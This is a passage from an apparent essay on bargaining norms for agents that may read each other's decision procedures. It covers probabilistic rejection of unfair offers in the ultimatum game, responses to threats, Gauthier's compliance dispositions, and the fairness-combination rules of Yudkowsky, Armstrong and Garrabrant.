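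Access to a decision procedure can provide much of this information. Bob's square-root utility function might be written in his code, whereas a human negotiator would have to guess it from his behaviour. But a standard that uses Bob's utilities gives him a reason to misstate them, and splitting the money equally does not.

If the parties can pay each other and value money roughly in proportion to its amount, an equal split of the surplus, measured from before anyone incurred costs, is hard to improve on. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give the same split in that case. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that CoCo needs binding agreements, side payments and risk-neutral players, and that no single solution suits every situation. When one side could easily acquire new ways to do harm, a designer should avoid CoCo and should also be wary of Nash's solution, since a worse disagreement payoff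 for Bob moved almost $15 to Alice. When the parties can't pay each other and nobody controls the disagreement point, the choice between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky depends on whether options that nobody takes should affect the division.

Economists have also tried to replace axioms with a practical test. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, supposes that people can sometimes impose an outcome other than the one their society's norm prescribes, at a cost to themselves, and works out which norm is easiest to sustain when everybody must want to follow it. That norm can be the Nash solution, Kalai–Smorodinsky or the equal monetary split, depending on the technology assumed for imposing outcomes. A designer who knows how deviations work in a particular setting could use this result to choose a norm. Two designers who don't know, or who assume different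 technologies, could still send out one agent that claims $66.67 of $100 for Alice and another that claims $50 for Bob, a total of $116.67.

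## Responding to an offer below the fair share

If one agent claims $66.67 of $100 and the other claims $50, at least one of them will have to answer an offer it considers too low. The ultimatum game reduces this to a single offer and a single reply. Suppose the two players are dividing $10 and the responder thinks her fair share is $5. She can commit to a policy for answering offers, and the proposer can read that policy before he makes his offer.

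### Three policies for the responder

The responder could accept every offer, as the standard theory recommends for someone who decides only after the offer arrives. She would never lose a deal, but a proposer who knows this policy has no reason to offer her more than the minimum.

She could instead refuse anything under $5. A proposer who cares only about money then offers exactly $5, since a lower offer earns him nothing. But if he sincerely thinks her fair share is $4.99 and won't go higher, she refuses, and a disagreement over one cent costs the two of them $10. She is treating every low offer as an attempt to exploit her, even though the proposer may only have made a mistake or judged the situation differently.

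The third policy is to accept low offers some of the time. In *Planecrash*, older children teach it to younger ones, using the machine that divides twelve jellychips. Suppose six each would be fair, but the proposer keeps seven and offers five. The responder should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7, so that he expects slightly fewer than six. If he keeps eight, she should accept with a probability below 6/8, by a somewhat larger margin. The children roll a die to decide, and whoever gets refused knows that it isn't a punishment. The responder refuses just often enough that he gains nothing by offering less than she thinks fair, and beyond that she tries to save as much of the deal as she can. (Yudkowsky had suggested a version without dice in 2013, in which an agent accepts an unfair bargain only if it leaves the other side worse off than a fair one would.)

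With this policy, the one-cent disagreement does almost no harm. The proposer would keep $5.01, so the responder can accept about 99.8% of the time, and each expects to lose only about a cent.

### The acceptance probability

Let F be the proposer's payoff from a fair deal, u his payoff from the deal he is offering, and d his payoff if there is no deal. If the responder accepts with probability p, he expects

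pu + (1 − p)d.

She wants this to be less than F. Subtracting d from both sides and dividing by u − d gives

p < (F − d)/(u − d).

The numerator is the proposer's gain from a fair deal compared with no deal, and the denominator is his gain from the deal he has offered. A greedier offer increases the denominator and so lowers the limit.

If she accepted with exactly this probability, he would expect F from either a fair or an unfair offer, so he would lose nothing by trying the unfair one. She should therefore accept with a slightly lower probability, and his expected loss should grow as the offer gets less fair. If every unfair offer cost him the same two cents on average, a proposer who had decided not to offer $5 would have no reason to offer $4 rather than $1, though she would much prefer $4.

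In the table below, the proposer loses an average of two cents for every dollar his offer is below $5. The two-cent figure is arbitrary.

| Offer | Limit on acceptance | Acceptance with margin | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.3% | 83.0% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $3 | 71.4% | 70.9% | $4.96 | $2.13 |
| $1 | 55.6% | 54.7% | $4.92 | $0.55 |

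Many other policies would make $5 the proposer's best offer. For instance, the responder could accept with a probability equal to the share he offers her. He would then expect $2.40 from offering $4 and $2.50 from offering $5. But she would accept $4 only 40% of the time instead of 83%, and would turn down half of all fair offers. The calculated limit lets her accept low offers as often as she can without making them more profitable than fair ones.

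Even so, the responder's leniency can lose her money if it tempts people to gamble on low offers. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay that applies the rule to a salary review, correctly objects that randomising can't get a higher offer out of a rational proposer than a fixed threshold would, and that it gives over-optimistic proposers an excuse to try a low offer. Against stubborn proposers, who would offer $4 under any policy, she gets $3.32 on average instead of nothing. Against tempted ones, who would have offered $5 if she had a fixed threshold but now try $4, she gets $3.32 instead of $5. Randomising is therefore the better policy if there is more than about one stubborn proposer for every two tempted ones. She can also discourage gamblers by accepting low offers less often. Accepting $4 only 75% of the time raises the proposer's average loss from two cents to 50 cents,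 but costs her another 32 cents on average.

### Costs, outside options and second offers

In the ultimatum game d, the proposer's payoff if there is no deal, is zero, so it is easy to forget, but leaving it out elsewhere can make low offers profitable. Take the car that is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, and suppose the buyer could get another car in the next town that would leave him $600 better off than having none. The surplus from dealing with this seller is then $2,400 instead of $3,000. If they split it equally, the price is $6,200 and the buyer gains $1,800, including the $600 he could have had anyway. Now suppose he offers $6,000, which would give him $2,000. The seller should accept with a probability below (1,800 − 600)/(2,000 − 600), or about 86%. If she leaves out his alternative, she calculates a limit of 1,800/2,000, or 90%. If she accepts at that rate and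 he buys the other car whenever she refuses, he expects $1,860, which is more than the $1,800 he would gain from the equal split.

Leaving out effort can have the opposite effect. In the children's puzzle, one child's work was worth three jellychips and the other's one, so the fair division of the twelve was seven and five. Suppose the child who did less work proposes six each. After subtracting effort, that child would get 5, compared with 4 under the fair division and −1 if there is no deal, because the work is already done. The limit on the responder's probability of accepting is therefore (4 + 1)/(5 + 1), or 5/6. A responder who subtracted effort from the deals but counted a refusal as zero would get 4/5 and refuse more often than necessary. One who ignored effort would think six each was fair and always accept it.

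A possible second offer changes the limit much more. Suppose the responder applies the table to the first offer, and the proposer can come back with $5 if she refuses. He should open with $1. She accepts about 5/9 of the time, which leaves him $9, and otherwise they settle at $5 each, so he expects about $7.22. The formula gives the correct limit if d is the proposer's actual payoff after a refusal. Here d is $5, so the limit is (5 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 0, and she should never accept the opening offer. In a negotiation with several rounds, the responder should therefore refuse early low offers, explain her policy, and randomise only on the proposer's last offer.

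A buyer might return with a better price because the car he was considering in the next town turned out to be a wreck, and a seller who refused to reopen talks would miss a good sale. But a seller who is known to reopen talks invites low opening bids. Without access to the buyer's reasoning, she can't always tell whether he has learned something new or is using a tactic. If she can read his decision procedure, she may be able to check whether he planned the second offer from the start.

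### Answering demands and threats

The proposer can use the same rule when the responder is greedy. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair, and her program refuses anything below $9. Always giving in would give people a reason to write such programs, but never giving in would leave both of them with nothing in this case. He can offer $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9 and otherwise make an offer she will refuse. At 55%, she expects $4.95, just under the fair $5, and he expects 55 cents.

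If he sometimes offers $9, his other offer has to be below $5 in case she is bluffing. If it were $5 and she would take it, she would average more than $5 and gain from her demand. If the other offer is $1 and she would take that too, offering $9 half the time gives her exactly $5 on average, so he must offer $9 less than half the time. When he can't tell whether she is bluffing, offering $5 every time is also safe, since it never gives her more than her fair share.

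Threats fit the formula as well, with "accept" now meaning "give in". Consider a game of Chicken in which both drivers lose 100 if they crash. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 5 and the second loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. The drivers could fairly toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. Instead, one of them commits to going straight. He gets 5 if the other driver swerves and −100 if she doesn't, so she should swerve with a probability below

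(2 + 100)/(5 + 100) ≈ 97.1%.

If she swerves 97% of the time, he expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the coin toss would have given him. The 3% chance of a crash outweighs what he hoped to gain over the coin toss.

The threatened driver expects −3.97 under this policy, compared with −100 if she never swerves and −1 if she always does. Once she has been threatened, the rule leaves her about 3 worse off than giving in, but she adopts it in the hope of receiving fewer threats. Suppose that every driver would threaten someone who always swerved, and that those who read her policy either agree to the coin toss or threaten her anyway. The rule then leaves her better off than always swerving if at least about half of them agree to the coin toss. That threshold assumes a crash is equally bad for both drivers, and it rises if she has more to lose than the driver threatening her.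 If a crash meant −1,000 for her and only −100 for him, she would still have to risk it 3% of the time, would expect about −31, and would need about 91% of them to agree.

Economists had studied threats of this kind long before. Thomas Schelling (1959), in *Randomization of threats and promises*, notes that in games of pure conflict, players randomise to stop an opponent from anticipating their moves. The responder in the ultimatum game, by contrast, publishes her probabilities and randomises only to make the penalty smaller. Schelling (1980) discusses that use of chance in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the threat won't be believed. Rocking the boat, which creates a small risk of drowning them both, is more convincing. A smaller risk also limits the damage if the threat fails.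 If a country threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and its enemy goes ahead anyway, the country still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding the war.

In Schelling's examples, the final outcome must be partly outside the threatener's control, because nobody would believe that a government would deliberately start a ruinous war after losing a throw of the dice. He imagines a black box containing a roulette wheel that may set off a war on any day until the enemy complies. The threatener cannot stop it. A responder can make the same kind of commitment with a program that rolls a die and acts on the result. However, Schelling's threats involve no notion of a fair share. The risk has to be large enough to frighten the opponent and small enough for the threatener to bear, and a country could use it to extort an unfair concession as easily as to resist one.

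To calculate the limit, the responder has to know the other side's payoffs. If she knows only a range, she should use the values that give the lowest limit, which are the highest plausible payoffs for him both if she gives in and if she refuses. Suppose the driver who won't swerve may have an armoured car, so his payoff from a crash could be anywhere from −100 to −10. At −10, the limit falls to 12/15, or 80%. If she swerves only that often, she crashes a fifth of the time and expects −20.8, so not knowing his payoffs leaves her much worse off. If she knows nothing about them, he might lose nothing in a crash, and she can be certain of not rewarding the threat only if she never gives in.

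This advice applies only when refusing an offer or a demand could affect someone's choice, because otherwise the loss from refusing achieves nothing. Without that condition, a driver would refuse to swerve for a boulder rolling down a hill, since she knows nothing of its payoffs either. She should swerve, because nobody rolled the boulder to make her do so and her refusal would deter nobody. For the same reason, a farmer shouldn't turn down the harvest from a field that yields less than its "fair" amount. People seem to draw this distinction in the ultimatum game, since responders accept $2 much more often when they know that the experimenter forbade the proposer to offer more. However, the distinction gives real opponents a motive to make it look as if a refusal couldn't affect their choices, by binding themselves first or sending someone with no authority to negotiate.

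Some warnings are not threats. A lender who will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying would do so for the money, whether or not the prospect of repossession makes anyone pay, so a borrower who refuses to give in loses the house.

The responder's own policy is harder to classify. She announces that if he offers too little, she will sometimes refuse, leaving both of them with nothing. Like most threats, refusing would cost her money, and she commits to it only to influence him. A proposer who has resolved never to yield to threats might therefore offer her $1. Refusing to take less than $5 differs from refusing to take less than $9 because it leaves him his fair share. But the payoffs don't show what a fair share is, so two agents with different fairness standards can each sincerely see the other as the one making threats.

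### Is it rational to refuse once the offer has arrived?

Suppose the responder has adopted the policy, the proposer offers $4 anyway, and the die comes up "refuse." Refusing now would cost her $4. It can't change the offer, and they will never play again. She should take the money if being rational means choosing the best available act, but refuse if it means acting on the best policy. A responder who accepts even when the die comes up "refuse" has a policy of accepting everything, and a proposer who could predict this would have offered $1.

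The philosopher David Gauthier defended a version of the second view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive morality from rational self-interest. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards people who share it, because no other disposition does as well in dealings with them. Gauthier also holds that once someone has acquired this disposition, it is rational to act on it.

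A policy that is rational to adopt isn't always rational to follow. Suppose a drug company pays Ann $10,000 to take a pill that will incline her to turn down money for the rest of the day. Taking the pill is a good decision. But if a friend then tries to repay a $50 loan and Ann can resist the inclination, she has no reason to turn the money down, because she was paid only for taking the pill. In the ultimatum game, the proposer chooses his offer by predicting how the responder will react. If she is going to back out of her policy of refusing low offers, he can foresee that, and the policy doesn't protect her. The case for following through is therefore much stronger here than in Ann's situation, but someone who judges acts one at a time can still reply that refusing is irrational, even if it is useful to be the kind of person who refuses.

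The dispute matters only for an agent that hasn't bound itself before the offer comes, because whether such an agent has a credible policy depends on which view it accepts. Even an agent that judges whole policies has no reason to refuse a low offer if the proposer didn't consider how the agent would reply and nobody will learn what it did.

A random policy also requires both sides to trust the random draw. *Probabilistic Negotiation* recounts its author's year-end review at a financial technology company, where they ran a risk-analytics team. Before the review, they gave their boss a list of probabilities. They would certainly stay if they got the top rating, and would stay with probability 90% after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company put them on a performance improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed. The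 boss didn't see the roll. The author had offered to fix the random number in advance in a way the boss could check later, but the boss thought this unnecessary. The episode is no evidence that the list improved the rating, which was only average. A commenter on the post warned that in a workplace less used to quantitative risk, the same list could permanently damage trust. Agents who can read each other's programs have less reason to worry about the draw, provided they can also check where the random numbers come from.

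### Gauthier's argument for accepting only fair deals

*Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) also sets out Gauthier's view of which deals a trustworthy person should join. A broadly compliant agent joins any arrangement that leaves it better off than not cooperating, while a narrowly compliant agent joins only if it gets at least a fair share. Gauthier assumed that everyone does better if all are just than if all are unjust, and that people are "translucent", meaning that each has a reasonably good chance of recognising how others make decisions. He argued that if broad compliance were rational, it would be rational for others to hold out for most of the gains, leaving broadly compliant people with very little. Narrowly compliant people don't give others this incentive, and in a society of them nobody gains by becoming greedier.

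Narrow compliance is the policy of refusing everything below the fair share, applied to a whole society. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that each narrowly compliant person has a reason to switch to broad compliance. Narrow compliers deter greed by giving up deals with greedy people. A broad complier benefits from that deterrence and takes those deals as well. Koons represents the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Two narrow compliers get 2 each and two broad compliers get 1 each, but if one is narrow and the other broad, the broad one gets 3 and the narrow one gets nothing. Each person does better by being broad whatever the other does, so people abandon narrow compliance and greed returns.

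The objection depends on greedy agents treating everyone alike. In Koons's examples, a greedy agent demands the larger share from every partner, and whether the agent gains from this depends on how many of them accept. If a proposer can read each responder's policy and adjust his offer, he will offer $5 to a strict responder and $1 to one who accepts everything. The strict responder's policy does not protect the one who accepts everything, who therefore has a good reason to become strict.

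When proposers can't tell responders apart, responders who accept low offers too often also make those offers harder for the others to deter. If $10 is being split and everyone accepts $3 offers 70% of the time, a proposer expects $4.90 from offering $3, so he does better by offering $5. But suppose some responders accept $3 offers 90% of the time, which gives him an expected $6.30 from each such offer. Once they make up more than one in fourteen responders, he does better by offering $3 to everybody, and the others have to refuse more often to deter him.

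Human responders refuse more often than the formula requires. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an article on a website of technical explanations, reports that people almost always accept $5 and reject lower offers with increasing probability. In one set of results, responders accepted 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. A proposer could therefore expect $4.74 from offering $4, $3.15 from offering $3 and $1.80 from offering $1, compared with $4.80 from offering $5. These averages cover both soft and strict responders, so proposers dealing with strangers did best by offering $5, though only by six cents. The penalty for offering $4 is close to what the rule prescribes, but the penalty for offering $1 is far larger than prescribed. Responders may be compensating for softer responders, or they may be angry, and the acceptance rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

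Koons proposes to prevent free riding by excluding free riders. An agent with the disposition he calls recursively narrow compliance joins an arrangement only if it gets at least a fair share and everyone else involved has the same disposition. A broad complier can still deal with greedy people, but recursively narrow compliers refuse to deal with it. In Koons's revised payoffs, two narrow agents get 3 each, two broad ones get 2 each, and if they differ, the broad one gets 1 and the narrow one gets nothing. Each agent therefore does best by matching the other, and both prefer to match on narrow compliance. However, recursively narrow compliers turn down even fair deals with anyone less strict, so the disposition is advantageous only when enough others share it.

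Koons also points out that there are infinitely many versions of recursively narrow compliance, one for each conception of fairness, and he treats the choice between them as a coordination problem. Two strict agents with different conceptions can refuse each other even when both are sincere and both would gain from a deal. With the acceptance rule they would usually reach a deal, but each refusal still wastes the whole surplus. In the $100 example, suppose Alice demands $66.67 and Bob, who thinks $50 each is fair, accepts just under three quarters of the time. They then lose the entire $100 slightly more than a quarter of the time because they disagree about $16.67.

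## Combining two different standards of fairness

Alice and Bob could settle on a deal that destroys only part of the $100, rather than risk losing all of it, as long as neither profits from having disagreed. Yudkowsky (2013) proposed deals of this kind in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, after a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop.

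His example is a prisoner's dilemma that two agents, Alice and Bob, play four times, knowing each other's source code. In each round, both get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Cooperating throughout gives (12, 12), with Alice's total first, and defecting throughout gives (8, 8). Suppose Alice reads Bob's code and finds that he will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, as long as she cooperates in all four. That would give (9, 14), which is better for her than the 8 she would get if they both always defected. She should still refuse, because if she accepted, anyone who could read her code would offer her only this deal.

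Now suppose Bob sincerely thinks that (11, 13) is fair, while Alice thinks (12, 12) is, and each sees the other's proposal as greedy. (These payoffs don't quite allow (11, 13), because Bob gains only two thirds of a point for each point he takes from Alice. The nearest they can get is (11, 12⅔), but the argument works the same way.) If Alice gives in, she rewards people for holding standards like Bob's, but if neither gives in, they get (8, 8).

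Yudkowsky suggests that they could both accept (10, 11). Alice thinks Bob should have got 12, and Bob thinks Alice should have got 11, so each thinks the other has lost a point by holding a different standard. Neither has rewarded the other for disagreeing, and both get more than 8. They can reach (10, 11) by randomising, for instance so that on average both cooperate in 2.4 rounds, both defect in 1.4, and Bob alone defects in the remaining 0.2.

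This is based on a definition of unexploitability that the workshop's participants had written on a whiteboard. Given some fair outcome, a rational agent should do worse than that outcome only if its opponent does too. If bargaining fails, the agent should do worse than the Nash equilibrium, here (8, 8), only if its opponent does too. An agent that follows this definition can't give in to blackmail, since that would leave it below the equilibrium and the blackmailer above it. But it can accept many outcomes between the fair one and the equilibrium, and Yudkowsky thought this was the new part.

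### Descending sequences

To find such an outcome, each agent can prepare a list that starts with the outcome it considers fair and continues with outcomes that are worse for both sides and increasingly unfair to itself. Yudkowsky's example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with the agent's own payoff first. The agents settle on the outcome where their lists meet. If their standards of fairness are too far apart, the lists may end before they meet, and the agents fall back on the Nash equilibrium.

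In that illustration, the agent gives up two points at each step and the opponent loses one. If Alice and Bob both use this rate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, her list begins (12, 12), (10, 11), (8, 10) and his begins (11, 13), (10, 11), (9, 9). The two lists meet at (10, 11).

An agent must not make its list gentler for opponents who claim more, or it would reward skewed claims after all. The rate at which the opponent loses also matters a great deal. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10 and each claims $6 as a fair share. Call the amount that Bob must lose for each dollar Alice falls short of her $6 the penalty, and let Bob apply the same penalty to her. By symmetry they end up with equal amounts, x. With a penalty of 10 cents, each gets the $4 that the other considers fair, minus 10 cents for every dollar by which the other falls short of $6:

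x = 4 − 0.1(6 − x), so x = 3.4/0.9 ≈ 3.78.

The two agents destroy $2.44 of the $10. With a penalty of 50 cents, as in Yudkowsky's list, each gets only $2 and they destroy $6. At 67 cents, no deal that both would accept is better than having no deal. Agents can therefore use a steep penalty without large losses only if their standards nearly match.

### Giving each party what the other thinks is fair

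In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a simpler rule. Each party names an outcome on the Pareto frontier that it considers fair, and each receives what the other's outcome assigns to it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Alice gets the 11 that Bob considers fair for her, and Bob gets the 12 that Alice considers fair for him. Both do better than at (10, 11). If two parties are splitting $10 and each claims $6, each gets $4.

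No rule can give either of them more without letting one get more than the other thinks fair. Alice won't let Bob have more than $4 unless she gets at least $6, and Bob sets the same limit on her. Since (4, 4) gives both the most these limits allow, a rule that adds a penalty can only leave them with less.

Under Armstrong's rule, the agents destroy the amount by which their combined claims exceed the surplus. In the $100 example, Alice claims $66.67 and Bob claims $50, so she gets $50, he gets $33.33, and they destroy the disputed $16.67. The acceptance rule would destroy over $25 on average.

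| Rule, when each claims $6 of $10 | Alice | Bob | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither accepts less than $6 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Alice offers $4, and Bob accepts two times in three | $4.00 | $2.67 | $3.33 |
| Descending sequences, 50-cent penalty | $2.00 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Descending sequences, 10-cent penalty | $3.78 | $3.78 | $2.44 |
| Armstrong's rule | $4.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |

Destroying part of a surplus may require a special arrangement. Suppose the car's owner and the buyer each claim $1,800 of their $3,000 surplus, so that Armstrong's rule gives each of them $1,200. No price can produce this outcome, because any sale produces the full $3,000. But they can agree to draw lots and trade at $6,500 with probability 80%, which is worth $1,200 to each on average. They must also commit not to reopen talks if the draw rules out the trade.

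The rule needs an addition for people who claim too little. If Alice and Bob are dividing $10 and each thinks the other should get $6, giving each what the other considers fair would take $12. Both find any split that gives them at least $4 each acceptable, but they still have to choose one.

### Why Armstrong's rule worried other commenters

Under Armstrong's rule, Alice's claim affects only what Bob gets, and vice versa. Neither gains or loses by claiming more than they think is fair, and several commenters thought this indifference was dangerous.

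One commenter imagined agents called pirates, which care first about their own payoff but break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side. A pirate facing Alice would claim all $10, because it would still get the $4 she considers fair and she would get nothing. A small penalty prevents this. If Alice deducts 10 cents from the pirate's share for each dollar she falls short of $6, the pirate gets $3.80 by leaving her $4 and only $3.40 by leaving her nothing. The same penalty restrains an agent that mildly enjoys harming others, as long as it values her loss of a dollar at less than 10 cents. More broadly, the commenter argued that when an agent has no stake in what happens to Alice, any noise in its preferences or communications can determine the outcome.

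The indifference also leaves the rule open to threats. Armstrong noted that because his rule wastes something, the parties may still want to negotiate to bring their standards closer together. Suppose Bob announces during those talks that he will claim all $10 unless Alice lowers her claim to $4. Carrying out the threat costs him nothing, since he gets $4 anyway. If Alice gives in and Bob returns to his old claim, she still gets the $4 he considers fair, while his share rises to $6. When another commenter raised the possibility of such threats, Armstrong agreed, but replied that every system is open to them. Even if a randomly chosen party dictated the outcome, each could threaten to be a worse dictator unless the other promised to be a better one.

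Yudkowsky worried that larger claims could spread through a population. Suppose almost everyone thinks an even split of $10 is fair and a few people will accept $4. Without penalties, someone who claims $6 still gets $5 from each member of the majority, and gets $6 instead of $5 from each of the few. Everyone therefore has a reason to start claiming $6, and once they do, they get $4 from each other instead of $5. With a 10-cent penalty, claiming $6 loses about 10 cents against each member of the majority, so it pays only if more than one person in eleven will accept $4.

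However, agents also have a reason to use small penalties. Suppose Alice and Bob each claim $6 and use a 10-cent penalty, and then Alice drops hers. Bob's share rises from $3.78 to $4, which is closer to what he considers fair, so he deducts less from Alice and her share rises from $3.78 to $3.80. Another commenter worked out that each side gains by shrinking its penalty as long as the other still has one, and that the result approaches Armstrong's rule. An agent that cared only about this one deal with a sincere opponent would want almost no penalty. Protection against pirates and opportunists is worth a smaller share when the agent may also meet them and can't tell them from sincere opponents.

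One commenter described Yudkowsky's penalty as pure blackmail, since Alice threatens to take money from Bob if he doesn't adopt a standard closer to hers, but thought it an acceptable kind of blackmail. Under Armstrong's rule, the commenter argued, Bob's claim doesn't affect his share, so he loses nothing by changing it. That defence works against a pirate, but a Bob who sincerely thinks $6 is his fair share may disagree, since he would be conceding a principle and protecting himself less against Alice's demands.

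### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) generalizes these ideas to any finite game. Garrabrant was looking for an agent that always cooperates with itself but is never exploited on average, even slightly. An outcome is a list of mixed strategies, one for each player, where a mixed strategy gives the probability of each available action. Each player has a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited and may include some in which the player exploits someone else. The players choose an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in everyone's fair set.

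Armstrong's rule and the descending sequences are both examples. If Alice claims $6 of $10 and applies no penalty, her fair set includes every division that gives Bob at most $4, even if she gets less than $6. If she applies a penalty, the limit on Bob's share falls as her own share falls.

Two arbitrary sets might not overlap, so Garrabrant restricts which sets can count as fair sets. For every outcome r, player i must have a set fᵢ(r) of mixed strategies, and its fair set must consist of exactly those outcomes r in which the strategy it plays belongs to fᵢ(r). The set fᵢ(r) can never be empty, and it must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its strategies. It must also vary continuously, in the sense that if a sequence of outcomes approaches r, and strategies drawn from their sets approach some strategy s, then s belongs to fᵢ(r). Together, these conditions ensure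 that whatever the others do, a player always has a reply that makes the outcome fair by its own standard.

These are the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. The players' sets combine into a map that takes each outcome r to all the outcomes built by drawing one strategy from each fᵢ(r). By the theorem, some outcome r belongs to its own image under this map. In that outcome, each player i's strategy lies in fᵢ(r), so the outcome belongs to every fair set, and the overlap can't be empty.

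The overlap must also contain a Pareto optimum. Because the overlap is closed and bounded and utilities are continuous, some outcomes in it give player 1 the highest payoff available there. We can then select the ones among these that are best for player 2, and continue through the remaining players. Moving from an outcome that remains to any other outcome in the overlap either makes someone worse off or leaves every payoff unchanged.

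### Two worked cases

Garrabrant illustrates the procedure with a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Let p be the probability that player 1 cooperates and q the probability that player 2 does. Their payoffs are

U₁ = 2q − p and U₂ = 2p − q,

so cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Mutual cooperation gives (1, 1) and mutual defection gives (0, 0). If each player feels exploited whenever the other gets more, player 1 requires p ≤ q and player 2 requires q ≤ p. The overlap contains the outcomes with p = q, and the best of these is full cooperation.

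Now suppose each player thinks that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. That would give the favoured player 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and the other 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. Each also applies a penalty of 0.1. Player 1 therefore accepts an outcome only if

0.8 − U₂ ≥ 0.1(1.1 − U₁).

Substituting the payoffs and collecting terms gives 2.1p ≤ 1.2q + 0.69, or

p ≤ (40q + 23)/70.

Player 2's condition is the same with p and q exchanged. The overlap is shaped like a kite, and its one Pareto optimum is the corner where both conditions hold exactly. Setting p = q gives 30p = 23, so each player cooperates with probability 23/30. Each player's payoff is then 2p − p = p, or about 0.77, compared with 0.8 under Armstrong's rule and 1 under full cooperation.

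The restriction on fair sets rules out penalties that are too severe for a case like this one. If the penalty were above 8/11 (about 73%), player 1 would regard even mutual defection as exploitation. It would then have no acceptable reply to an opponent who always defects, and an overlap would not be guaranteed. The corresponding limit in the 6-and-6 example is two thirds, the point at which no acceptable deals remain.

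In Garrabrant's third example, the procedure doesn't determine a single outcome. Player 1 again feels exploited only if player 2 gets more, so it requires p ≤ q. Player 2 always cooperates and considers any outcome fair in which it cooperates, whatever player 1 does. The overlap therefore contains every outcome with q = 1, from (1, 1), where player 1 also cooperates, to (2, −1), where player 1 defects. Moving along this range always helps one player and hurts the other, so all of these outcomes are Pareto-optimal and the procedure may pick any of them. If it maximised player 1's payoff first, as in the existence argument, it would pick (2, −1), which is worse for player 2 than mutual defection. Starting with player 2 instead would give (1, 1). The same problem arises when two people each think the other deserves $6 of $10, because their overlap contains a range of Pareto-optimal splits.

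In the comments on *Cooperative Oracles*, a reader suggested repeating the procedure with the Pareto-optimal outcomes as the new set of possibilities. The reply was that this breaks the existence argument. The original possibilities include every combination of the players' strategies, so a player can always escape exploitation by changing its own strategy. If only Pareto-optimal outcomes are allowed, one player's change of strategy may lead to an outcome outside the set.

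DiGiovanni and colleagues use a similar procedure in program games, where each program announces a set of outcomes that it would accept in place of a failed bargain. A selection function then picks an efficient outcome from the overlap of these sets. They argue that choosing this function doesn't create a new bargaining problem, because a player who dislikes it can change its announced set to get the same result as under a function it prefers. The players still have to agree on one function, as they might on a programming language, but they have no reason to disagree about which one.

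This works for sets that players choose strategically. It doesn't help the unconditional cooperator in Garrabrant's example, which would have to exclude outcomes it considers fair. If a player's set is supposed to express its real judgement of fairness, narrowing the set to influence the selection misrepresents that judgement.

### Three or more parties

Garrabrant's existence argument works for any number of players, but it takes their fair sets as given. Nobody has a satisfactory account of what those sets should be when there are more than two players. Under Yudkowsky's definition, an agent may do worse than fair only if its opponent also does worse. With several opponents, it isn't clear which of them must also do worse.

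Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have $12 to divide, they all have to agree, and Alice thinks $4 each is fair. If she accepts less than $4 whenever someone else also gets less than $4, Carol can propose $3 for Alice, $3 for Bob and $6 for herself. Alice accepts because Bob also gets less than $4, and Carol profits. Alice could instead require that the other two get less than $8 between them. Carol can then propose $3 for Alice, $1 for Bob and $6.50 for herself, and destroy the remaining $1.50. Alice could prevent this by requiring that Bob and Carol each get less than $4, but then Bob has to lose money even if Alice's dispute is only with Carol.

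Armstrong's rule has a different problem because Bob and Carol may disagree about what is fair for Alice. If each person gets the highest amount that anyone else considers fair for them, Alice and Bob can take all the money by both declaring that they deserve $6 each and Carol deserves nothing, even if Carol thinks $4 for each of the three is fair. If each person gets the lowest amount instead, Alice and Bob gain nothing from this declaration, but either of them alone can reduce Carol's share to nothing. If each person gets the average of the two opinions, the same declaration gives Alice and Bob $5 each and Carol nothing.

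DiGiovanni and colleagues extend their results to any number of players and find no new kind of difficulty. These results guarantee each player a minimum payoff, but they don't settle how much more a player may take before the others should object.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed giving a third party the money that two disagreeing agents would otherwise destroy. If Alice and Bob each claim $6 of $10, each gets $4 under Armstrong's rule, and Charlie, the third party, gets the remaining $2. But Charlie then profits from their disagreement. He could pay Alice 50 cents to claim $7, which would leave her share at $4, cut Bob's to $3 and raise Charlie's to $3 before the bribe. The commenter foresaw bribery and suggested deducting a little from people's shares to discourage it, or bringing in so many agents that bribing them would be impractical. Neither helps when everyone has to be a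 party to the same deal, because no outsider is left to take the money.

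## Whether claiming a larger fair share pays

Yudkowsky says that under the rejection rule, an agent can't gain by claiming a higher or lower fair share than other agents assign it, and other agents can't gain by assigning it a lower fair share than it claims. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a passage of *Planecrash* in which the older children explain that the rule is meant to ensure that neither side expects to profit by distorting its estimate of what is fair. When Alice and Bob divide a fixed sum, Bob can assign Alice a lower fair share only by claiming a higher one himself, so it's enough to check whether an agent can gain by changing its own claim.

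### Claims against a fixed opponent

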